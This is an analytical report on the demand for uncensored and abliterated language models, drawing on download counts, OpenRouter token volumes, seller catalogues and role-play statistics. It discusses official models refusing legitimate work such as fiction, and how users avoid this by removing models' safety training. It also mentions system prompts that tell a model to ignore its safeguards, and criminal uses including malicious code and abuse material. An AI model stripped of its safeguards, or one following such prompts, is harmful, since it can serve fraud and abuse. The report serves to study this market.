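Between September 2025 and May 2026, many old and obscure models in the catalogue gained hundreds of thousands of pulls. The gain depended mostly on how many versions the entry had. Entries with five versions typically gained about 160,000 pulls, those with 17 about 460,000, and those with 33 about 800,000. Falcon 2, a general model, and DuckDB-NSQL, which writes database queries, both have 17 versions, and they gained 462,000 and 453,000 pulls respectively. One or more scripts probably went through the catalogue and pulled one version after another, since it is very unlikely that people independently became equally interested in two such different models.

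Automated pulls inflated the uncensored entries' counts too. DolphinCoder, which has 35 versions, went from 141,100 pulls in Ollama's December list to 940,100 in May, and *llama2-uncensored* went from 1.4 million in about January to 2.6 million by May. The twelve uncensored entries gained 11.1 million pulls between September and May. Judging by ordinary entries with similar numbers of versions, about 7.4 million of those were probably automated. Without them, the twelve would have had about 10 million pulls by May, still more than five times huihui-ai's total.

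The scripts seem to have skipped community uploads, since one of huihui-ai's entries has 14 versions but only 1,172 pulls. Automated traffic therefore inflates the ratio of official to abliterated pulls, but only slightly for popular models. Removing 800,000 pulls from Qwen3's official count lowers its ratio from 159 to 154.

Script pulls matter much more for EXAONE 3.5, a model from the South Korean company LG. Another little-used entry with 13 versions gained 352,000 pulls over the period. If scripts added as many to EXAONE's entry, it gained only about 146,000 other pulls, and its lead over the abliterated version was about 3 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

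### Older entries and tutorials

Official releases lead in Ollama's all-time totals, as they do in Hugging Face's. For Qwen3, the official release's lead over the abliterated version was even wider in recent pulls. The official total on Ollama's *qwen3* page rose by 3.1 million, from 26.8 million in mid-April to 29.9 million at the end of May. The abliterated version gained 13,300 pulls from mid-April to June. That is 233 official pulls for each abliterated one, compared with 153 in the mid-April totals.

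Tutorials also raise the ratio, because their writers need an example that works for everyone and usually choose a standard model from the catalogue. This may be why Llama 3.2, which is small enough to run on almost any computer, has by far the highest ratio in the first table. No public figures separate pulls prompted by tutorials from the rest. If they made up nine tenths of Qwen3's official pulls, the remaining tenth would still outnumber the abliterated version's pulls by 16 to 1.

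Like Hugging Face downloads, pulls include models that people try and abandon. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne and its partner Censys scanned the internet for Ollama installations left open to outsiders and found 175,108. Machines on home and telecom networks stored more models on average than others but were less often running one, so many home users evidently collect models they seldom run.

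Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common model families in the scan, but the family labels don't show how many copies were uncensored, because Ollama labels a Dolphin model built on Llama as "llama". The scan also found at least 201 installations (0.1%) with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. That figure counts prompts and doesn't measure how many models had altered weights. People who leave their installations open to the internet may differ from other home users.

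### Models loaded from Hugging Face

The most serious gap in Ollama's figures is that they presumably leave out models users load directly from Hugging Face, which add to Hugging Face's count instead. Cognitive Computations, which makes Dolphin, recommends this method on its Hugging Face page, *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*. People who want an official model have less reason to do this, since Ollama's catalogue already has one, so the gap probably makes the uncensored share look too small.

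Counting Ollama users' downloads from Hugging Face could greatly increase the figure for uncensored Gemma 4, but the official release would still be ahead. HauhauCS's uncensored E4B copy had 437,000 monthly downloads in a June listing on Hugging Face, many times what huihui-ai's version had on Ollama in April. The official Gemma 4 entry on Ollama went from 4.3 million pulls around April 21 to 8.8 million in May. Even if every download of the HauhauCS copy came from an Ollama user, the official entry gained about ten times as many pulls in a month.

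By contrast, Qwen3.6's official entry on Ollama gained only about a million pulls between late April and May, while the leading uncensored GGUF copy of the 35B model had 2.72 million downloads on Hugging Face in the 30 days to mid-June. Counting only Ollama pulls would miss most of the demand for uncensored versions of this model.

Hugging Face's figures, in turn, leave out people who got the official model from Ollama. Uncensored copies had an estimated 47% to 55% of this model's GGUF downloads once LM Studio's count was included. Adding a million official pulls from Ollama lowers that share to between 40% and 46%. The true share may be slightly higher, because the million also includes pulls of the 27B version of Qwen3.6.

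## Hosted inference: what providers offer and what customers run

Uncensored models have a far smaller share of hosted inference than of downloads. In October 2026, the two models that the marketplace OpenRouter described as uncensored together processed about 3.6 billion tokens a week. Four leading official open-weight models processed about 63 trillion a week, which puts the uncensored share at about 0.006%. Much of that gap exists because the two uncensored models are small and more than a year old. Official DeepSeek models of similar age and price had only about 15 times as much use on average. Few companies offer uncensored models, and it isn't clear how much that reflects customers' wishes rather than providers' caution.

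### What a token count measures

Unlike a download count, a token count goes up only when someone runs the model. Providers usually bill by the token, so they record the length of every request and answer. A customer who tries a model once adds very little to the total compared with a company that uses it every hour.

Token counts don't show how many people use a model. A chatbot has to process the whole conversation again before each answer, so long chats use tokens quickly. Suppose each exchange adds 300 tokens. After 40 exchanges the conversation is 12,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 246,000, because it processed 300 for the first exchange, 600 for the second and so on. Coding agents, which read many files before changing one, can use far more.

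Hosted inference matters most for large models, which few people can run at home. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 276 GB, roughly 14 times the memory LM Studio recommends for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Makers of uncensored models mostly work with small models. In the data from 10a Labs, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on an ordinary laptop.

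### Two uncensored models in a catalogue of 500

OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to many companies' models by passing each request to a provider that runs the chosen model. In August 2026 it covered more than 500 models and 80 providers, according to Contrary Research.

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 in OpenRouter's catalogue on October 3, 2025. That count may be slightly low, because OpenRouter's *TheDrummer* page describes Cydonia 24B V4.1, a version of a Mistral model, as "uncensored" and gives its release date as September 27, six days before the check. However, OpenRouter may have added the model after the check or described it differently at the time.

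A year later the number had hardly changed. In early October 2026, OpenRouter offered Cydonia and Venice Uncensored, which together made up less than 0.4% of the catalogue. Four others are borderline. Skyfall and UnslopNemo are role-play and storytelling models from the maker of Cydonia. The other two are Nous Research's Hermes 4 models, whose training goals included "lower refusal rates", according to OpenRouter's *Nous* page. Counting all six brings the share to about 1%. The catalogue may contain other altered models whose descriptions don't mention refusals.

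### Token volumes

OpenRouter ranks models by the total tokens they process in requests and answers. The table compares the six models with four official open-weight models from the top ten in late October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appears twice because OpenRouter counts its October 17 update, "1017", separately.

| Model | Group | Date (2026) | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice Uncensored | Uncensored | October 2 | 1.38 billion |
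| Cydonia 24B V4.1 | Uncensored | October 5 | 2.19 billion |
| UnslopNemo 12B | Borderline | October 5 | 734 million |
| Skyfall 36B V2 | Borderline | October 5 | 225 million |
| Hermes 4 70B | Borderline | May | 2.83 billion |
| Hermes 4 405B | Borderline | January | 353 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Official | Late October | 35.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Official | Late October | 17.4 trillion |
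| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (Xiaomi) | Official | Late October | 5.32 trillion |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Official | Late October | 5.19 trillion |

The figures for Venice Uncensored and for Cydonia and related models come from OpenRouter's *Venice* and *Drummer* pages. Those pages don't give a period, but the figures are almost certainly weekly. The equivalent page for DeepSeek showed 18.5 trillion tokens for V4.1 Flash in mid-November, close to its weekly 17.4 trillion in the October rankings and far below its monthly 123 trillion. In May, OpenRouter labelled the same kind of figure for Hermes 4 70B "Weekly Tokens". The figure for Hermes 4 405B is a daily count from OpenRouter multiplied by seven.

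With the two uncensored models as U and the four official ones as O, the share in billions of tokens is:

3.57 / (3.57 + 63,310) = 0.006%

Adding the borderline models raises the share to 0.012%. The true share is probably lower, because O excludes every official model outside the top ten and several in the top ten that may also be open-weight.

Some of the missing data would raise the uncensored share. OpenRouter excludes requests that a user or app keeps private, and people who use uncensored models may choose privacy more often. If the rankings missed nine out of ten tokens from uncensored models and none from official ones, the uncensored share would be 0.06%.

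Coding agents probably account for much of the official total, and coding rarely requires a model that refuses less. If only one official token in a hundred came from the kind of conversation people have with uncensored models, the uncensored share of those conversations would be 0.6%. Request counts are less sensitive to long inputs, but OpenRouter publishes them only for the nine largest developers. In the week beginning October 19, all other developers together had 8.3% of text requests. That is a very loose upper limit for the uncensored models, since the group also includes Xiaomi and Nvidia.

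About 2,100 people would account for all 3.57 billion tokens if each had the 40-exchange conversation described above every day, using 1.7 million tokens a week. One heavy user can also distort a total this small. Willison (2025), in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, noticed that his plugin's users had put 480 million tokens through Qwen3 14B in a month, apparently because of one person. That person would have made up about 8% of Venice Uncensored's weekly use.

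### Official models of the same age

Developers tend to move to newer models whatever their policies on refusals, so little can be learned about the effect of refusals by comparing a small model from July 2025 with the leading models of October 2026. A fairer comparison uses four official DeepSeek models released between March and September 2025. On OpenRouter, these cost $0.25 to $0.27 per million input tokens, while the two uncensored models cost $0.20 and $0.30.

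In mid-November 2026, DeepSeek V3.1 processed 60.4 billion tokens a week, V3 0324 24 billion, V3.2 Exp 13.6 billion and V3.1 Terminus 5.72 billion. These four models averaged about 26 billion, compared with an average of 1.8 billion for the two uncensored models. V3.1 Terminus came out in the same month as Cydonia and processed only 2.6 times as many tokens.

So age and price seem to explain most of the gap. The four DeepSeek models are also far larger than the uncensored ones and probably more capable, which could account for some of the remaining 15-to-1 difference. A matched comparison would need the token count for the official Mistral model that Venice Uncensored is based on, in the same week and at the same price.

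### How far downloads predict hosted use

In the ATOM Report, Lambert and Brand also use OpenRouter's data. Monthly token counts for the ten most used open models show rapid turnover. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek's share peaked at 75.6% in June 2025 and had fallen to 31.1% by January. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% the next month despite few downloads.

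Meta's Llama did the reverse. Its share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. In March 2026 Llama was still second in total downloads, with 476 million. The shift from American to Chinese models appears in both downloads and tokens, consistent with the correlation Lambert and Brand report. But the two measures can differ widely for a single family, so the estimate that uncensored models have 2% to 3% of downloads can't be used as an estimate of their share of hosted use.

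A top-ten list can't settle the question either. Over the 30 days to late October 2026, the tenth most used model on OpenRouter, among open and closed models, processed 23.2 trillion tokens. At its weekly rate, Venice Uncensored would process about 6 billion in that time, so its usage would have to grow almost 4,000-fold to make the list.

The market has also become very sensitive to price. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that between March and July 2026, Chinese open models grew from a small fraction to more than half of OpenRouter's usage, while the company's revenue per token fell by about 60%. This price sensitivity puts uncensored models at a disadvantage. When OpenRouter offered Venice Uncensored for free, about 90% of the model's tokens were in requests rather than responses. With that mix, its October price works out at about $0.27 per million tokens,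 compared with $0.06 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017.

OpenRouter is also only part of the market. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put its traffic at more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter's rankings don't include traffic from companies that host uncensored models themselves, such as the role-play site that ran two Dolphin models, or from people who go directly to a provider.

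### Companies that sell unrestricted models

Venice is the best documented of these sellers. It commissioned its main uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, who altered Mistral-Small-24B. Other people have since made dozens of copies of that model. According to 10a Labs, Venice sells a later version for $0.20 per million input tokens and an uncensored role-play model for $0.50. It also sells a version of GLM 4.7 Flash altered with Heretic. Consumers can instead pay a flat fee, which Bankless listed as $18 a month or $149 a year in early 2025.

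Venice reports a 2.2% refusal rate for its commissioned model. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), which announced the two companies' partnership, repeats that figure and lists 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't describe the test questions.

The number of Venice customers would not show how many people use uncensored models. The company offers 144 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and image and video generators. A customer could subscribe for privacy, or for access to many models in one place, and never use an uncensored one.

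Featherless, by contrast, hosts almost any open model. It had more than 30,000 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Featherless.ai pulls in $20M to scale serverless hosting for open-source AI models* (2026). That July, Featherless (2026) reported 781 models under its "uncensored" filter. This is at most 2.6% of the catalogue, but several hundred times as many as OpenRouter offered. The company says most people who look for such models want them for creative writing and role-play.

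GetLatka's *Featherless AI* page lists 10,000 customers for the company in April 2026 and revenue of $250,000. That revenue equals one month's subscription, at $25, from each customer. If all 10,000 subscribed for a year, revenue would be about $3 million.

Even if these customers used only uncensored models, they would probably add little to those models' overall share. Uncensored models would need about 640 billion tokens a week, or 64 million per Featherless customer, to make up 1% of the combined total for them and the four official models on OpenRouter. The subscription limits each request to roughly 32,000 tokens, so all 10,000 customers would have to send about 285 maximum-length requests every day, a rate that only a few automated users might reach.

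By autumn 2026, companies were also selling altered versions of the large Chinese models that dominate OpenRouter. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* page advertises abliterated versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM 5.3. It says that several independent providers run each of them, but gives no usage figures. Uncensored models of this size are evidently no longer too large for providers to host, although the price may still deter customers. Another seller's page, *abliterated-model*, lists a price of about $5 per million tokens, more than 80 times that of the official V4.1 Flash 1017.

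### Weak demand or limited supply

Providers may have several reasons to reject uncensored models. A provider generates the answers on its own computers, so it faces more legal and reputational risk than a site that only stores files. It also depends on card payment processors, which can drop customers they consider risky. OpenRouter's catalogue is consistent with such caution, since only one of its more than 80 providers runs Cydonia and only one runs Hermes 4 405B.

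OpenRouter has been less cautious, promoting Venice's model in a July 2025 announcement and offering it for free. Featherless attracted investors with a catalogue open to almost any model. Legal and reputational worries may deter many providers, but customers can still find an uncensored model in minutes.

Venice Uncensored got little use even when it was free. In April 2026, OpenRouter's *Venice* page for the free version showed 22.4 million tokens a day, or about 157 million a week. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a free official model, processed 5.49 trillion in a week that October, about 35,000 times as many. Price can't explain that gap, but Nemotron's greater capability and six months of growth at OpenRouter can explain some of it. Limits on free access may also have lowered the April figure, since the paid version had almost nine times the free version's use by October. The free version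 could handle only a quarter as much text at once as the paid one.

Weak demand can also limit supply. Assuming list prices and the same mix of requests and answers, OpenRouter's customers were spending about $370 a week on Venice Uncensored and $700 on Cydonia in October 2026. If a suitable graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, running one continuously costs $336 a week. A second provider would have to split the revenue with the first, so it could decline to offer the model even if it had no concerns about the law or card companies.

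Weak demand better explains the low use of the uncensored models that providers do offer. Most hosted use comes from businesses and developers, who seldom ask for anything an official model refuses. People who want fewer refusals can instead run an altered model at home, as millions of downloads of the altered Qwen3.6 copy suggest many do, or use an official model that is already permissive enough. For example, the ten most used models for role-play on OpenRouter are all official releases.

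Demand for an altered version of a leading model could be much higher, and supply rather than demand may limit its use. None of the six uncensored and borderline models on OpenRouter is based on a leading 2026 model. A developer who wanted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with fewer refusals had to find a specialist seller, and may not have known any existed.

The clearest test would be for one provider to run the official and altered versions of a model at the same price and speed, and publish the token counts for each. Featherless already has most of the necessary data, because its subscribers pay the same flat fee whichever version they choose. The only hint it has published is on a page promoting an uncensored copy of Gemma 4 26B, where the company calls the official model one of the most used on its service and makes no such claim for the copy.

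If the altered version of a popular model had only 2% of that model's tokens at Featherless, limited supply could hardly be the main reason for its small share elsewhere. A 40% share would be harder to interpret, since many people presumably join Featherless for its uncensored models. It would then help to know what happened when a general marketplace such as OpenRouter added an altered copy of a leading model at the official price. Providers could also say why they don't offer certain uncensored models and how often customers ask for them.

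## Role-play on OpenRouter: permissive demand met by official models

Official models already meet much of the demand for models that refuse less, so the small share of uncensored derivatives in hosted use doesn't mean that this demand is low. In mid-2025, role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter, and about 15% of all role-play on the site was labeled "Adult". In September 2026, official releases handled at least 68% of role-play there, while the two models that OpenRouter describes as uncensored probably handled less than 1%.

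### How OpenRouter classified the requests

The 2025 figures come from a December 2025 study by Aubakirova and Midha, who worked with OpenRouter staff on data covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The study was still the current edition on OpenRouter's website in August 2026.

OpenRouter passed a random 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google service that sorts text by topic. The researchers, who had no access to the text itself, grouped those topics into categories. Role-play includes the topics "Roleplaying Games" and "Adult" as well as some creative dialogue, while literature and creative writing have a category of their own. Consistent labels began in May 2025, so the role-play figures cover about seven months.

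The Google service read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In a role-play app, a prompt usually opens with a description of the character and the setting, which the app sends again with every message. A fantasy adventure that turns sexual after 20 exchanges would probably keep its gaming label. A character description with sexual details could put a whole conversation under "Adult", even if the rest was tame. The study doesn't report how often the labels were wrong.

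The sample also depends on which users agreed to share their data in exchange for a discount from OpenRouter. Hobbyists have more reason to accept than companies with confidential documents, which would inflate role-play's share. People who write sexual material may prefer to give up the discount for privacy, which would make the adult portion of role-play look smaller than it is. The study also excludes uncategorized requests from most of its analyses. If the 52% figure excludes them, role-play's share of all open-model use was below 52%.

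### What people used open models for

Programming came second, with 15% to 20% of open-model tokens. Role-play probably led by more in requests than in tokens, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. If open models follow that pattern, a lead of about 3 to 1 in tokens would be roughly 10 to 1 in requests.

Most role-play doesn't obviously involve anything a model would refuse. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled gaming, 15.6% "Writers Resources" and 15.4% "Adult". If open models have the same mix, adult role-play accounted for about 8% of their tokens. That is a much better starting point for estimating demand for fewer refusals than role-play's full 52% share, although it misses mislabeled conversations and every other reason for wanting fewer refusals.

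Aubakirova and Midha suggest that role-players like open models partly because these models have fewer content filters and people can uncensor them. Their data doesn't separate altered models from official ones, so it can't show whether this is right. Closed models, whose weights outsiders can't alter, still processed 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Fewer refusals could explain the shift to open models, but so could price. Role-play was one of the cheaper uses on the site and cost less than the median of $0.73 per million tokens.

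DeepSeek is the clearest case of official models serving this demand. Its models processed 14.37 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, more than those of any other open-model developer. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of their use. For Qwen, which ranked second by tokens, programming made up 40% to 60%.

It is less clear what served the rest. Open models from outside China had 43% of role-play tokens in late 2025, but the study doesn't name them. (Its text implies that Chinese models had about 15%, but a chart caption describes the two groups as roughly equal.) Most fine-tunes made for role-play would belong to the non-Chinese group. None of their makers was among the ten largest developers of open models, the smallest of which had 0.82 trillion tokens. Only one of the ten, the German company TNGTech, is known mainly for modifying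 other companies' models, and it merges versions of DeepSeek. Many small makers could still have had a sizable share together.

### From MythoMax to DeepSeek

Role-play fine-tunes used to be a more obvious choice. OpenRouter's *MythoMax 13B* page calls MythoMax one of the most popular fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B. It gives a release date of July 2, 2023, which must be slightly too early because Meta didn't release Llama 2 until July 18. The page doesn't give MythoMax's past rank, so the model may have been near the top of OpenRouter's overall list or popular only among similar models.

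Models like this are hard to classify as uncensored derivatives, because their makers mainly wanted better fiction. The model card for *Mythalion 13B*, which combines MythoMax with another model, Pygmalion-2, lists the intended use as fictional writing for entertainment. It warns that the model was not trained to be safe and that its training data included lewd and offensive text. Such a model may refuse little because nobody taught it to refuse, rather than because someone removed its refusals. This kind of use already had commercial backing, since the role-play site SpicyChat had sponsored Pygmalion-2's training.

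By May 2026, much larger official models had overtaken MythoMax, which ranked 205th on OpenRouter by weekly use. Early in the period that Aubakirova and Midha studied, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processed more than half of all open-model tokens. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, such as MythoMax, lost share over the following year. Aubakirova and Midha note that people often run small models on their own machines, so total use of these models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

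The old fine-tunes also lost their price advantage. According to OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Roleplay (RP) and Creative Writing* (2026), the newer version of DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.05 per million input tokens in September 2026, while MythoMax's cheapest provider charges $0.08. DeepSeek charges more for output, $0.16 compared with $0.11, but role-play apps resend the conversation with every message, so most of the bill is for input. MythoMax users therefore usually pay more, for a far smaller model. MythoMax can also take in only 8,192 tokens at once, or about 27 exchanges of 300 tokens each, before the start of the story no longer fits, while V4 Flash can take in about a million.

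The same page has a leaderboard that counts only role-play tokens, which makes it the best evidence on what replaced the fine-tunes.

| Developer | Models named | Share of role-play tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Two versions of V4 Flash, V3.2 and V4 Pro | 47.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7.3% |
| MiniMax | M3 (free) | 5.4% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.0% |
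| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 | 4.0% |
| Not named | All other models | 32.1% |

Every named model is an official release. Even if all the unnamed ones were uncensored derivatives, official models would have 68% of role-play. (A later page, OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, also lists only official models, but it ranks them by all their tokens, including those for coding.)

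OpenRouter's role-play leaderboard covers about 7.2 trillion tokens, apparently for one week. In early October, Venice Uncensored and Cydonia together processed about 3.6 billion tokens a week. If all of that was role-play, their share was about 0.05%. OpenRouter doesn't state the leaderboard's period, but it can't be a single day, because the leading model's 2.07 trillion role-play tokens a day would add up to more than its total for the week. If the period was a month, the two models' share would be about 0.2%. Counting the four borderline models, such as Hermes 4 and UnslopNemo, would roughly double either figure.

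Role-play has also become a much smaller share of OpenRouter use. The 2025 figures imply that it was about 30% of all tokens, across open and closed models, late that year. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 127 trillion tokens for the week of September 7 to 13, 2026. If the leaderboard covers one week, role-play was less than 6% of that. Role-play tokens had more than tripled, but total traffic had grown about 18-fold. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how people use open models now.

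### Why an official model can be enough

People who role-play through these services can usually choose their model. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* listed Janitor AI, where users create and chat with their own characters, as the largest role-play app, with 31.2 billion tokens. SillyTavern, an interface that connects to any model, was second. The page doesn't state the period, but even if the total covers a month, Janitor AI alone used about twice as many tokens a week as Venice Uncensored and Cydonia processed for all their customers in October. Many of these users could have chosen an uncensored model, but most of the traffic went to other models.

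Sokhansanj's tests showed that official models differ greatly in how much they refuse, so someone who finds one too strict can try another instead of looking for an altered copy. The tests didn't cover adult fiction, though, so they don't show which official models are permissive about it.

A company that runs an app can also permit adult fiction through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Some developers allow this in services for adults. The model is then working as its developer intended, and all of its use counts towards the official release.

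Writing quality matters too. Role-players want a model that remembers the plot and keeps characters consistent. To get that, they may well choose a strong official model that sometimes refuses over one of OpenRouter's small, older uncensored models, while still wishing the official model refused less.

The volume of adult role-play suggests that official models often comply with adult requests. If "Adult" still accounted for 15.4% of role-play tokens in September 2026, adult role-play came to about 1.1 trillion tokens a week, roughly 300 times the combined total for Venice Uncensored and Cydonia. Almost all of it must have gone to other models, and mostly to official ones unless the unnamed third of the leaderboard differs greatly from the rest.

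A token count includes requests that a model refuses, so some of the 1.1 trillion tokens could be from failed attempts, though people probably wouldn't keep paying for those. Aubakirova and Midha also found that some groups of DeepSeek users left and then came back two or three months after they started, which they attribute to people trying alternatives and finding DeepSeek a better fit. These returning users could be satisfied role-players, but the data doesn't separate them from programmers.

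A stronger objection is that OpenRouter's users are a selected group. People who found official models too restrictive may have left for Featherless or for a copy on their own computer. OpenRouter's figures show that official models satisfy a large number of role-players, but not what fraction of all role-players. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* also warns that a higher token total doesn't by itself mean people prefer a model for a given task.

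### How often people meet refusals

The most direct measure of unmet demand would be how often official models refuse ordinary users and how many of those refusals are mistakes. Token counts can't show this, and neither can test sets such as HarmBench, which consist of requests that a safety-trained model is expected to refuse.

The limited evidence comes from particular kinds of work. Refusals were enough of a problem in criminal courts and the military that researchers tried to remove them, but the official models Fafuła used never refused to predict stock prices. A court clerk and an investment analyst could therefore form opposite impressions of the same model that are each accurate for their own work.

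An average refusal rate would hide how often a model refuses a small group of users. Suppose 2% of a model's requests are for violent or sexual fiction, and the model refuses half of them but nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is only 1%, and most users never see a refusal, but the fiction writers find the model almost useless. If they all switch to an uncensored derivative, the official release loses only 2% of its requests.

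### Why people choose uncensored models

Evidence on why people use uncensored models comes mostly from sellers, model descriptions and forums, which reflect different groups of people. Featherless reports that role-play is a leading use of its service, and it is also a leading purpose in makers' descriptions of their models. On GitHub, cybersecurity tools far outnumber sexual role-play applications, probably because programmers use the site to share tools.

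Some people do want these models for crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Even there, sexual role-play was one of the main uses, along with malicious code and hacking. Experienced members also helped newcomers build cheaper alternatives to criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. But 32 listings can't show how common criminal use is, especially when they come from forums where you would expect criminal use.

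Paying for a service is better evidence of a strong motive than downloading a model for free. The same study reports that many of the 14,000 active users of one role-play service paid $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would earn about $280,000 a month. The study also found that the uses of such services included child sexual abuse material, so sexual role-play can't always be treated as harmless.

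There is less evidence of other motives. The downloads of R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, suggest some interest in political answers that the original wouldn't give. Some of Venice's customers may mainly want privacy, and curiosity probably explains many downloads of the heavily publicized Gemma copy. People may also want franker answers to medical questions. Health is one of the twelve largest categories on OpenRouter, but that data doesn't show how often models refuse such questions or whether users then switch models.

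### From use to demand

The share of users who choose uncensored derivatives can be smaller than the share who want fewer refusals when official models meet some of that demand. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 200 want adult fiction. If official models satisfy 190 of them and the other 10 use an uncensored derivative, the derivative's share is 1%, although 20% of users want something a strict model would refuse. If every official model then became strict and all 200 switched, the share would rise to 20% without any change in what people wanted.

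So the share of derivatives depends on demand, how strict the official models are, whether people know that uncensored models exist, whether their computers can run them, and how good the altered copies are. A low share still shows that few people find official models so restrictive that they will go to the trouble of switching. On OpenRouter that group is tiny. Among people who download GGUF copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B it may be about half, although switching takes them almost no effort.

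The popularity of an uncensored model is not evidence that many people want harmful help, because people who download one usually can't choose which refusals to remove. A novelist who wants a convincing murder scene and a fraudster who wants a phishing script can download the same model, and Hugging Face counts one download for each. Even if uncensored derivatives had a dominant share, almost all of their users could be writing fiction.

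A small proportion of users with bad intentions could still do serious harm. One fraudster can send thousands of messages, so the proportion of such users is a poor measure of the damage they do.

Changes in official models could separate these motives better than any single share. If a developer began to permit adult fiction but kept its other restrictions, people who wanted an uncensored copy only for that would have less reason to download one. If downloads of the model's uncensored copies then fell sharply compared with those of similar models whose rules hadn't changed, that would be good evidence that fiction had been the main reason people downloaded them. If downloads barely moved, the more likely motives would be security work, politics, crime or a general dislike of being refused.
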